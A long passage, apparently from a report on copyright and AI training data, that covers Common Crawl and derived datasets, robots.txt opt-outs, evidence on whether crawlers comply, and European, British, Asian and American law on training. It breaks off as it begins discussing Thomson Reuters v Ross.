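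A raw snapshot is too messy to train on, so other groups filter it. In 2019 Google researchers made C4, an early and influential text dataset, from a single snapshot taken that April. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped very short pages and pages containing a word from a list of obscenities, and removed repeated passages. About 750 gigabytes of English remained. Google released the program but not the text. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, then ran it and put the result online, where it remains. A site owner could have refused CCBot in April 2019, but few had any reason to, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until August 2023.

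FineWeb is about a hundred times larger. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released it in 2024 with 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, the oldest from 2013. The company extracted the text again from the raw pages, discarded adult sites by their addresses, kept pages that a classifier judged to be English, and applied quality rules partly borrowed from C4. It removed near-duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so an article that CCBot captured twenty times could appear twenty times. Hugging Face has since added newer snapshots and made a companion dataset, FineWeb2, in more than a thousand languages. FineWeb's open licence covers the collection but gives nobody rights in the articles.

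All these datasets exclude sites that refused CCBot at the time of the snapshot, but they usually reflect no other opt-outs, so they miss many. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that refuse AI crawlers by name, the share that also refuses CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. A site that refuses GPTBot but not CCBot may still be in every new snapshot. A developer that trains on Common Crawl and wants to respect these opt-outs has to look them up itself.

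Applying recent opt-outs to older web snapshots is quite feasible. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an openly released language model from 2025, checked which sites refused AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites from older snapshots as well. Common Crawl also archives robots.txt files, so anyone can check what many sites allowed in a given month. A frontier developer has far more staff and computing power than a university team, and would struggle to argue that filtering old snapshots is impractical.

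### Removal requests to Common Crawl

Some publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete the articles it already holds. Reisner's *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, published in *The Atlantic* on 4 November 2025, reported that the articles were still there. The passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* accuses the foundation of opening "a back door" to paywalled news and apparently lying to publishers about it. Reisner named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that had trained on the archive.

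Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then use a script in the browser to cover the text if the visitor has not paid. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, saves the page without running the script, which is how it collected the paywalled articles.

Skrenta replied the same day, denying that Common Crawl had lied and saying that it does not go behind paywalls or use any method designed to evade access restrictions. That is a defensible description of what the crawler does, since the server sends it the full text. It is less helpful to a developer in Europe, where a court might decide that someone who had not paid did not have lawful access.

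His answer on removals largely confirms the complaint. He explained that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. A publisher that looks up its own site may therefore see "no captures" while its articles remain in the files. Hiding the addresses does little to stop developers, who normally download every file in a snapshot rather than searching for individual pages.

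Keeping an archive fixed lets researchers repeat each other's work. It also keeps the index accurate, because the index records where each page sits within a file and removing one page would shift the others. But Common Crawl could publish corrected files with a new index. Skrenta's stronger point is that a small team looks after many petabytes of data, so the obstacle is cost. Even a full deletion would not remove the copies that developers had already downloaded.

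In 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to Search Engine Land, the group claimed that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and only later said that technical costs and delays prevented full removal. Another group, the News/Media Alliance, complained that some members' articles remained in the archive more than two and a half years after they had asked for removal. *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline*, published by Playwire, a company that sells advertising services to publishers, describes the cease-and-desist letter and adds that Common Crawl's public registry of opted-out sites contains no instructions for developers who use the archive.

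The registry could still help publishers more than deletion would. If the law or a code of practice required developers to filter their data against it, an entry would also affect copies that developers had downloaded years earlier.

### Images distributed as links

LAION-5B, the dataset in the Kneschke case, contains only links to pictures and their captions. LAION compiled these from Common Crawl, relying on the research exception. Users download the pictures themselves, often with a free program called img2dataset.

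This gives photographers a second chance to refuse. If Kneschke's agency had deleted the preview, new users of the dataset would have found a dead link. Since 2023 the program has also skipped any image whose server sends a "noai" message, unless the user turns this check off. But few sites use such signals. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found a similar "noai" tag in the code of 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

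LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. People who had downloaded the original list still had it, along with any pictures they had fetched. A photographer who opts out after a dataset is released is similarly unlikely to get their pictures removed from existing copies.

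### Books from shadow libraries

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser released Books3, a collection of about 196,000 books in plain text. The books came from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated e-books. Presser wanted independent developers to have the kind of book data he believed OpenAI had. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included Books3 in its public training set, the Pile, and Meta used it to train the first Llama model. The site that hosted the file took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents creative industries. By then, copies had spread through file-sharing networks.

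Library Genesis is a much larger shadow library. American court records show that Anthropic downloaded at least five million book files from it in 2021, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror the next year. Meta also downloaded books from Library Genesis. Both companies claimed fair use, and American courts have since assessed those claims. Anthropic later agreed in a settlement to destroy its pirated files.

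Opt-outs have almost no effect when developers get books from shadow libraries. A novelist cannot edit a shadow library's robots.txt, and the people who upload her book don't care what she permits. Penguin Random House began adding a refusal of AI training to its copyright pages in late 2024. That page usually survives in pirated files, so a developer could search for the refusal and discard the book, but a developer willing to download from a pirate site seems unlikely to do so.

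Under European law, a pirated copy fails the lawful access condition whether or not the rightsholder has opted out. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have also promised to keep their crawlers away from websites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers. That promise concerns future crawling and would not require a developer to remove books it collected in 2021.

### One site's opt-out, followed through training

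Suppose a Slovenian beekeeper has written about her hives online since 2018. On 1 March 2026 she edits her robots.txt to disallow CCBot, GPTBot and every other AI crawler she can find. She has 300 articles by then and writes about 40 more a year. At the end of 2026 a developer trains a model on Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2026.

If there were 60 snapshots before her opt-out, and each had a 10% chance of including any given article, an article from 2018 has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.9⁶⁰) of appearing in at least one. An article that was online for only the last twelve has a 72% chance. (Real captures are less independent than this, because Common Crawl favours some sites over others.) After March, CCBot obeys her robots.txt and does not crawl her site, so her opt-out has kept about 33 new articles out of the archive, one tenth of what she has written.

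A developer that relies on the permissions in force when Common Crawl made each snapshot will keep nearly all of the other 300. A developer that applies her current robots.txt to every year, as the Apertus team did with robots.txt files from January 2025, will remove everything filed under her address. If each training run is a new use of the work, as the publisher argues about old copies, developers would have to take the second approach, but no court has confirmed that argument.

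Even the second approach misses some copies. If the beekeeper moved to a new web address in 2021, her earlier articles are filed under the old one, which may now have no robots.txt or belong to somebody else. If members of a gardening forum that allows all crawlers pasted in a dozen of her articles, those copies are filed under the forum's address.

A filter that searches for her address can miss a copy of her article on swarming whether it runs before or after the developer removes duplicates. If the developer removes duplicates first, the program may keep the forum's copy and delete the one from her site, so the filter finds nothing to remove. If the filter runs first, it deletes her site's copy and leaves the forum's. Only comparing the text itself would catch the forum's copy, and the developer would need to keep something to compare it with, such as a digital fingerprint.

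Republished datasets make opt-outs even harder to apply. Some leave out web addresses, so nobody can match their text to a robots.txt file. Newer datasets also contain pages that a language model has rewritten. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, for example, combines filtered Common Crawl text with about two trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it rephrased from web pages. If the beekeeper's advice on treating mites was rephrased this way, a search for her sentences may not find it. If only the facts remain, copyright may not cover the new version.

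### Crawlers that identify themselves

Anyone who runs a website can test whether a crawler that identifies itself obeys robots.txt, because the server records every request. Liu and colleagues set up two sites and ran this test from September 2024 to March 2025. One site used an asterisk to refuse all crawlers, and the other refused each AI crawler by name.

Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt: those of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, and two of OpenAI's, including GPTBot. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. The ninth, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without reading the file.

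The experiment used only two sites, but it covered the training crawlers of several leading American developers, and none of them disobeyed. It could not test whether Google leaves opted-out pages out of training, because Google-Extended has no crawler of its own that would appear in server logs. The shared signal of October 2026 will be equally hard to check from outside, so publishers will have to trust the companies or get evidence from inside them.

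A larger study found less favourable results for crawlers in general. In 2025 Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University tracked 130 self-declared bots in their university's web logs for 40 days. They changed the robots.txt files in stages, first asking bots to slow down, then to avoid certain pages, and finally to avoid almost everything. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Bots that gather data for search engine optimisation complied most, followed by AI crawlers, while search engine crawlers were among the least compliant.

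This is compatible with the result from the two test sites, because most of the 130 bots do not belong to leading AI developers. Kim and colleagues also found that some apparent violations came from impostors using the name of a compliant crawler. A site owner who sees a request for a forbidden page under the name "GPTBot" should check whether it came from one of OpenAI's published network addresses before blaming OpenAI.

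Request counts can mislead in other ways. ScalePost, which tracks AI traffic for publishers, reported that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to just over 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. Abu-Fadel cites the figure in an article about voluntary compliance, where it makes compliance look poor. But that is 1.5 million requests, or close to 1,000 checks per property per day. The robots.txt standard lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for up to a day, so a few checks a day per crawler would normally be enough. This average is no evidence that the four companies ignore the file, though it can't show whether any one crawler skips it.

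### Crawlers that do not

Most evidence of crawlers ignoring opt-outs concerns retrieval. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 third-party services that fetched pages for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one read and obeyed it properly. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's own products both obeyed it.

A later test produced worse results for the large companies. In *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, Search Engine World gave twelve assistants two secret web addresses each, one of which robots.txt disallowed. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page, but the other nine did, including Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. Copilot's request came through Diffbot, an outside scraping company, and looked like it came from an ordinary browser. Grok's requests came from 17 network addresses in several countries and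 were disguised as Mac browser traffic.

This was one round of tests on one site, and a person had pasted in each address. Companies can fairly argue that fetching a page at a user's request is more like browsing than crawling, but that does not seem to justify disguising the assistant.

TollBit reported that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. TollBit helps publishers charge for AI access, so it benefits when they worry about this, but the figure is in line with the other tests. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which also sells blocking tools, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared ones, which Perplexity disputed. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment for web access, cites the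 episode and notes that nothing on a server enforces robots.txt.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to identify crawlers that give false names. They created 20 fictitious websites that served slightly different facts to each visitor. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked chatbots about Alice. A chatbot that placed her in Los Angeles must have got its information, directly or indirectly, from the second crawler.

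The method worked for 18 of the 22 chatbots tested. Six chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown only to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, and Moonshot's Kimi appeared to switch between many such browser identities. Ten repeated facts shown only to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or the search engine Brave, and in many of these cases the chatbot's developer had no known connection to the search engine. A publisher that refuses every AI crawler but admits search crawlers, so that it appears in search results, may therefore still supply content to those chatbots.

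The researchers then took half the sites offline and added a robots.txt file that refused all bots to the other half. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating facts from both groups. Seiden and colleagues do not call this a violation of robots.txt, because the crawlers had collected the pages before the file was added. As in the beekeeper's case, the opt-out did not remove existing copies, which here were in a search index rather than an archive.

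None of these tests shows that a leading developer secretly crawls opted-out sites for training. But a company that disguises its page fetchers could also disguise its training crawlers, and a site owner would have trouble noticing. Text that a chatbot fetches for a user can also enter training by accident if the company later trains on its chat logs.

A developer can also follow the rules for its own crawlers but buy text from someone else. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt a leaky solution because it addresses only direct scraping. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt with crawlers they run or have others run for them, but it is less clear whether this covers a ready-made collection that a supplier scraped for many customers. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for publishers, called the shared signal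 "window dressing" because the four companies had not promised to stop buying from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl.

As with LAION's dataset, the developer still needs its own exception or licence for the copies it makes. But if the supplier's files don't record where each page came from, the developer can't check for opt-outs, and the publisher is unlikely to find out that its pages were copied.

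### Refusing the connection

A site can also refuse to send pages to AI crawlers. Its server, or a service such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, examines each request and returns an error or a puzzle if the visitor looks like an unwanted bot. The simplest systems check the name the crawler gives, while better ones also check its network address and behavior. These systems may block a crawler that the site's robots.txt allows.

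Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% served the browser but refused the crawlers. Of those 1,433 sites, only 35 also disallowed the crawlers in robots.txt.

The other 1,398 sites have better protection against a crawler that ignores requests, but they may have a weaker legal position. An error message blocks a single request. It does not mention text and data mining, and someone who finds the same article in an old snapshot will not see it. A developer could therefore argue that the publisher never expressly reserved its rights. The publisher could reply that an automated refusal is clearly machine-readable, but it could avoid the dispute by adding a few lines to robots.txt.

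Blocking also cannot separate search from training when both rely on the same crawler. A site that wants to stay in Google Search but refuse training has to state that preference instead, and Apple has a similar arrangement. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Cloudflare's option for blocking AI bots stopped 17 AI crawlers but let Apple's through. Cloudflare did not publish the list of blocked crawlers, so a customer could easily believe that the option stopped them all.

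A site has to detect a disguised crawler before it can block it. Requests from 17 addresses that imitate a Mac browser look much like requests from 17 readers, and a site that tightens its filters will start turning real readers away. Blocking still makes scraping harder, and it can help a publisher in court. A company that ignored robots.txt can say that its crawler overlooked the file, but that excuse is much less believable if the server refused its declared crawler and the company came back disguised as a browser. Signatories of the Code of Practice have also promised not to circumvent effective technical protection.

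## Can a developer escape European rules by training elsewhere?

A developer can mostly escape European copyright law by training elsewhere. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers only the copying done within its borders, and the largest American developers already do most of their training in the United States. The EU has tried to close this gap with the AI Act, which imposes copyright duties on developers that sell a model in Europe, wherever they made it. Lawyers disagree about how far those duties reach.

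### Where the copying happens

Courts in the EU choose the applicable law under the Rome II regulation. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, describes two steps. A court first applies the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. That law covers only acts committed there. A Hungarian publisher can therefore ask a Budapest court to apply Hungarian law to Google's training, but the claim fails if Google made all its copies outside Hungary. According to Guadamuz, Google argued much the same at the hearing in *Like Company* and added that a court would have to analyse each act individually.

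Suppose a developer's crawler running in Virginia fetches the dolphin article from a server in Budapest. The new copy is on a disk in Virginia, so American law governs it. If the developer then sends the file to Dublin for cleaning, Irish law governs the copies made there, and the developer must rely on Article 4 or get a licence for them. A developer that wants to avoid European copyright law therefore has to keep every step outside Europe.

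Text is easy to move abroad for training. At four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens in the original FineWeb dataset take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could carry across the Atlantic in under 14 hours. Moving a training cluster is much harder, but American developers don't need to move theirs. Opt-outs therefore bind companies that train in Europe more tightly than their American competitors. The French developer Mistral, for example, would have to rent computers abroad to get the same freedom.

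A European court may still be able to hear a case about foreign training. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, explains that each member state's own rules decide whether its courts can hear a claim against a company based outside the EU. But even if a court hears the claim, the claimant may have to rely on American law, and the developer could then argue fair use. Suing a developer based in the EU is simpler, but the choice of court can limit which damage the claim covers. In Milejska's example, a German rightholder can sue an Irish developer in Ireland for all the damage, or in Germany for only the damage suffered there.

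At the *Like Company* hearing, Advocate General Szpunar asked Google about the location of training, on the premise that the law of the country where the training occurred would apply. In his Opinion, he treats protection against training outside the EU as a separate, hypothetical issue on which his views may be provisional. He is more definite that the press publishers' right can apply to the chatbot's answers without breaching territoriality.

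In *Grand Production*, an earlier case about television streaming, he suggested that a member state's copyright law could apply to a stream that people in the EU could reach, even if the original broadcast was meant for viewers elsewhere (The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*). By that reasoning, a developer that trains in Virginia could still infringe European rights through what its chatbot shows a reader in Budapest.

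Some scholars would change which country's law governs training. Alexander Peukert has described an approach that applies the law of the country where the scraped server is located. Another approach would apply the law of the developer's home country. Poesen objects that each would create a new loophole, because publishers could choose servers in strict countries under the first and developers could move to lenient countries under the second. The server rule also has a problem with services such as Cloudflare, which keep copies of web pages around the world and answer each visitor from a nearby one. A crawler in Virginia may receive a Hungarian article from a server in Virginia, and the rule would then apply American law.

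Poesen suggests applying the law of the place where the effects of the infringement are felt. European law would then apply to a model trained in America and sold in Europe. But a model sold in many countries would be subject to the copyright law of each, and its developer might in practice be limited to the material that the strictest law allows.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court in 2023. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures listed in a LAION dataset, and Getty argued that it owned millions of them. The case looked like a good test of unlicensed training, because the UK has no copyright exception for commercial text and data mining.

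The court never decided that issue. Getty withdrew the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that any training or development happened in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Its claim under the separate database right fell with it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The judge, Joanna Smith, later had wording added to the court's order stating that she had not ruled on the withdrawn claim (Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Even a company with its head office in London can therefore train a model abroad without British copyright law applying to the training.

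Getty's remaining claim concerned the finished model. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. Under section 27(3) of the 1988 copyright act, this includes an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright, such as a pirated book printed abroad. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that Getty applied this rule to the model's weights, arguing that making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI*, it argued that section 27(3) does not require a copy.

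On 4 November 2025 the judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule on infringing copies could in principle apply to a model (Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had never stored any of Getty's works, even if Stability had copied them while developing the model.

Her reading fits the words of the statute better than Getty's does. A cook who photocopies fifty recipe books while writing her own may infringe their copyright, but her book is not a copy of theirs unless it reproduces their text. The result is still awkward, because a developer can train a model in Virginia in a way that would be unlawful in London, then offer it in London the next day.

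The judge allowed Getty to appeal, and wrote that its case had "a real prospect of success" on a point about which reasonable lawyers may differ (Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). A win for Getty would make the place of training much less important in Britain, because importing a model could infringe copyright if training it in Britain would have. Developers might respond by keeping the weights on American servers, letting British customers use them over the internet, and arguing that they had not imported anything.

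A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich court found in GEMA's case that OpenAI's models did contain copies, which Getty had not argued about Stable Diffusion. If weights contain a work, training abroad gives a developer much less protection, because it copies the work in Germany each time it installs the weights on a server there.

### Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

A developer that wants more certainty than American fair use offers could look to Asia.

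| Country | Commercial training without a licence | Opt-out from the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (Article 30-4) | Generally allowed | No |
| Singapore (section 244) | Allowed for computational data analysis | No |
| United Kingdom (section 29A) | Not allowed; the exception covers only non-commercial research | No |

*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) sets out the three conditions of Japan's Article 30-4. The purpose must not be to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, the use must stay within what that purpose requires, and the use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright holder's interests. Ordinary pre-training generally qualifies because computing which words tend to follow which others is not enjoyment, unlike reading a novel for pleasure.

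It is less clear whether the exception applies when a developer wants the model's output to resemble particular works. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs suggested that training a model to reproduce one illustrator's protected drawings may have enjoyment as one of its purposes, which would put the training outside the exception. Yamada notes that some commentators read the law more generously and would deal with similar outputs only when somebody uses them.

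The condition about prejudice lets some owners refuse. It removes the exception for copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. The agency thought it could also do so for scraping a site that blocks AI crawlers, if there are signs that the owner plans to sell the content as such a database. A robots.txt block may therefore help a Japanese newspaper with a data business, but it probably would not help a hobbyist who blocks crawlers only out of dislike for AI.

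Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone copy works for computational data analysis, including for profit, and contracts can't remove this right. The Act lists training a program to recognise images as an example. A developer must have lawful access to the works, so it can't bypass a paywall, and it can't knowingly use pirated copies. It may share its copies only for limited purposes, such as checking results or joint research.

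Rosati is more sceptical. She examines European and British law, with comparisons to the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and concludes that no exception or open-ended defence fully covers unlicensed training. Her conclusion is well founded for pirated books but seems less persuasive for open web pages in Singapore, where the statute covers using works to improve a computer program.

Britain's copyright law gives developers little reason to move there. In 2022 the government planned an exception that would allow mining for any purpose, but it dropped the plan the following year. In December 2024 it proposed something close to the EU's Article 4, with an opt-out. Rosati reports that the consultation attracted over 11,500 responses. Among people who answered through the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's proposal. In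 its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government no longer preferred the opt-out approach but did not choose another. The exception from 2014 therefore remains in force. The UK has stricter rules for commercial training than the EU but, after *Getty*, little power over models trained abroad.

### The AI Act as a condition of sale

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained. Article 53(1)(c) requires anyone who places such a model on the market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training. Both duties also apply to developers that release their weights for free.

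The duties apply only to model providers. Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that they do not cover organisations that only scrape the web or compile datasets. Common Crawl and LAION therefore do not need a policy under the Act for their datasets, although copyright law still applies to any copying they do in Europe.

Models used solely for research or internal work before commercial release are also largely exempt. A developer could train a model in America on opted-out text and use it only in its own laboratory without needing a policy or a summary under EU rules. The exemption is sensible for an academic experiment, but it means that the rules can apply to the sale of a frontier model and not to the research that produced it.

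Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus (European Commission's *AI Act*). The original proposal for the package, published in November 2025, left Article 53 unchanged.

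### Can a recital reach training in America?

Recital 106 of the AI Act applies the duty to have a copyright policy wherever the relevant copying takes place, although Article 53 itself does not mention training abroad. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) quotes the recital's explanation that this is "necessary to ensure a level playing field". Otherwise, a provider could gain an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

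Several scholars, including Peukert and Rosati, think the Act therefore extends EU copyright standards to foreign training. As Poesen summarises their argument, requiring a provider to have a copyright policy would be pointless if the provider did not also have to comply with EU copyright law. The EU has used market access this way before. Its data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even if they process the data elsewhere.

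Poesen and Quintais disagree. They argue that a duty to have a policy does not change where copyright law applies. If EU copyright law does not cover training in Virginia, a policy for complying with that law need not cover that training either. A recital is also a weak basis for such a large extension. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that recitals help to interpret a law's articles but lack the same legal force, and the Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles.

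Quintais, interviewed by Preiss (2025) in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, suggested deleting the recital. Meta and Google supported the research project behind his report and would benefit from its conclusion. He states that he worked independently, and Poesen reached the same view of the law.

The AI Act almost certainly does not turn foreign training into copyright infringement. Quintais observes that breaching the Act does not automatically infringe copyright, and that individuals can complain to the AI Office but cannot enforce the Act's copyright duty themselves. If a developer copied a publisher's article in Virginia, Recital 106 would not give the publisher a European claim for damages.

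The recital has more force as a guide to what the AI Office may require. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to comply with opt-outs expressed under Article 4, and a publisher expresses an opt-out in the same robots.txt file wherever the crawler is. If the duty covered only training in Europe, it would hardly affect the developers that matter most. The article can be read either way, so a court could rely on the recital to choose the wider reading without contradicting the text. The AI Office therefore has a good argument for requiring a policy that covers training in the United States.

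Even then, it is uncertain how far providers must comply. Quintais asks whether they must comply fully, make reasonable efforts or merely have a formal policy, and concludes that the wording suggests some actual compliance is required. A provider would surely fall short if it adopted a policy of respecting opt-outs but its crawlers ignored them. It would have a better defence if a software error made it miss one opt-out in a thousand.

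### What signatories promised

The Code of Practice avoids much of this argument. Preiss reports that earlier drafts suggested duties outside the EU, but that the drafters later removed the references to Recital 106. The final text of July 2025 still affects crawling outside Europe, because signatories' commitments are not limited to crawlers located there. A signatory that follows robots.txt as promised will respect a Hungarian publisher's robots.txt opt-out even when its crawler runs in Virginia.

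The copyright chapter also requires signatories to put their copyright policy in writing and assign responsibility for it within the company. They must take proportionate technical steps to prevent their models from producing infringing output, and forbid infringing uses in their terms of service. They must name a contact point for complaints from rightholders. A publisher can use it to ask why a crawler ignored its robots.txt, though the signatory may dismiss complaints that are clearly unfounded.

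About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promises about copyright. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

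### Fines and access to the market

The maximum fine for a negligent or intentional breach is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. If the same developer made a fifth of its turnover in the EU, withdrawal would put €4 billion a year at risk, far more than the fine.

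A developer cannot easily confine the effect of European opt-out rules to Europe. It could train one model without opted-out text for the EU and another with it for everyone else, but it would then pay for two training runs. If leaving out the text does little harm to the model, the developer can save money by training one model without it and selling that model everywhere. European rules could therefore change training in America, even though European copyright law does not apply there. If the text proved very valuable, the developer might train on it and release the model in Europe late or not at all. It would lose revenue from European customers but could still build the model.

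By the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months, which is little time to finish a contested investigation. It had also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them on complying. A provider can challenge a decision before the EU courts, and the reach of Recital 106 would be an obvious ground for an American developer. A challenge to the first large fine may therefore settle whether the recital's reach extends to training outside the EU.

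### What can a rightholder prove from a data summary?

The AI Office published its template for the training summaries on 24 July 2025. For text, a provider has to report the size of its dataset in one of three bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. The provider names the large public datasets it used, describes other sources such as user data and synthetic data, and states whether it has bought licences from rightholders, though it does not have to name them. For its own scraping, it identifies its crawlers, states when they collected the data, and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

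Milejska expects the summaries to let creators verify whether developers used their works and respected their opt-outs. According to KIberblick, Szpunar also refers rightholders to the summaries to check compliance. A list of domains allows only part of this checking. If the beekeeper's site is listed, she has good evidence that the developer scraped it, but she can't tell which of her 300 articles the developer took. If the summary gives a collection period of January 2024 to June 2026, she also can't tell whether the developer took them before or after her opt-out on 1 March 2026.

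If her site is not on the list, she learns very little. The site may fall just below the top 10%, or the developer may have taken her articles from Common Crawl, in which case it can name the archive in the summary without listing the sites in it. She could look up her site in Common Crawl's index, but a match would not show that her articles passed the developer's filters.

Open projects can offer better evidence. The universities behind Apertus published a summary for their model and the code for reconstructing its training data, so an outsider can check individual sites. A company that publishes only the required summary discloses far less. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a full list of sources would help competitors copy its dataset. Under the Act, the AI Office is also supposed to take trade secrets into account.

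A summary may still help a publisher start a case. A court might order the developer to disclose more if the summary lists the publisher's domain. A large news group can also cite its listing when negotiating a licence, where it needs less proof than in court.

The template does not require developers to state where they made their copies, and Getty's training claim failed on that point. A publisher could use a summary to show that a developer scraped its site and still be unable to show that any copying took place in Europe. If the copying took place in the United States, the publisher can sue there, and American courts can order the developer to hand over internal records about its training data.

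## What have the American lawsuits changed?

American lawsuits have made it expensive to train on pirated books, but they have not stopped anyone from training a frontier model. In 2025 two federal judges in California found that training a language model was fair use on the evidence before them. An appeals court rejected a fair use defence in September 2026, but that case concerned a legal search engine that wrote no text. No appeals court has ruled on a generative model, and a pending decision in New York about OpenAI matters more than anything so far.

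### The four factors

The US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors when a copier claims fair use:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. A transformative use, one with a different purpose or character from the original's, counts in its favour.
2. The nature of the work. Copying a factual work is easier to justify than copying a poem.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
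4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

A non-profit educational purpose helps a university somewhat under the first fair use factor, but the university can still lose if its copies replace sales, and a company can win even though it makes money from the copying. The US Copyright Office concluded that AI training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that each case requires weighing all four factors (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*).

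An opt-out is not a set factor in this test. In Europe, the beekeeper's robots.txt can take her articles out of the general exception, but an American judge would ask what the developer did with the articles and whether that harmed the market for them. Her opt-out might still help her rebut a claim that she had silently agreed to the copying. News publishers suing OpenAI make this argument in a brief summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They say that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use and by blocking bots.

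Ignoring robots.txt is not a separate offence either, at least according to Sidney Stein, the judge in that case. One of the publishers, Ziff Davis, argued that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical protection by ignoring the file. Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 and compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

Lost licensing income can count as harm under the fourth factor, but only if the licensing market is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Courts set this limit because every copier could have paid a fee, so counting every unpaid fee as harm would make the factor always favour the owner. Judges disagree about whether the market for AI training licences qualifies.

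### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, contains millions of headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. The start-up Ross Intelligence built a competing search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy.

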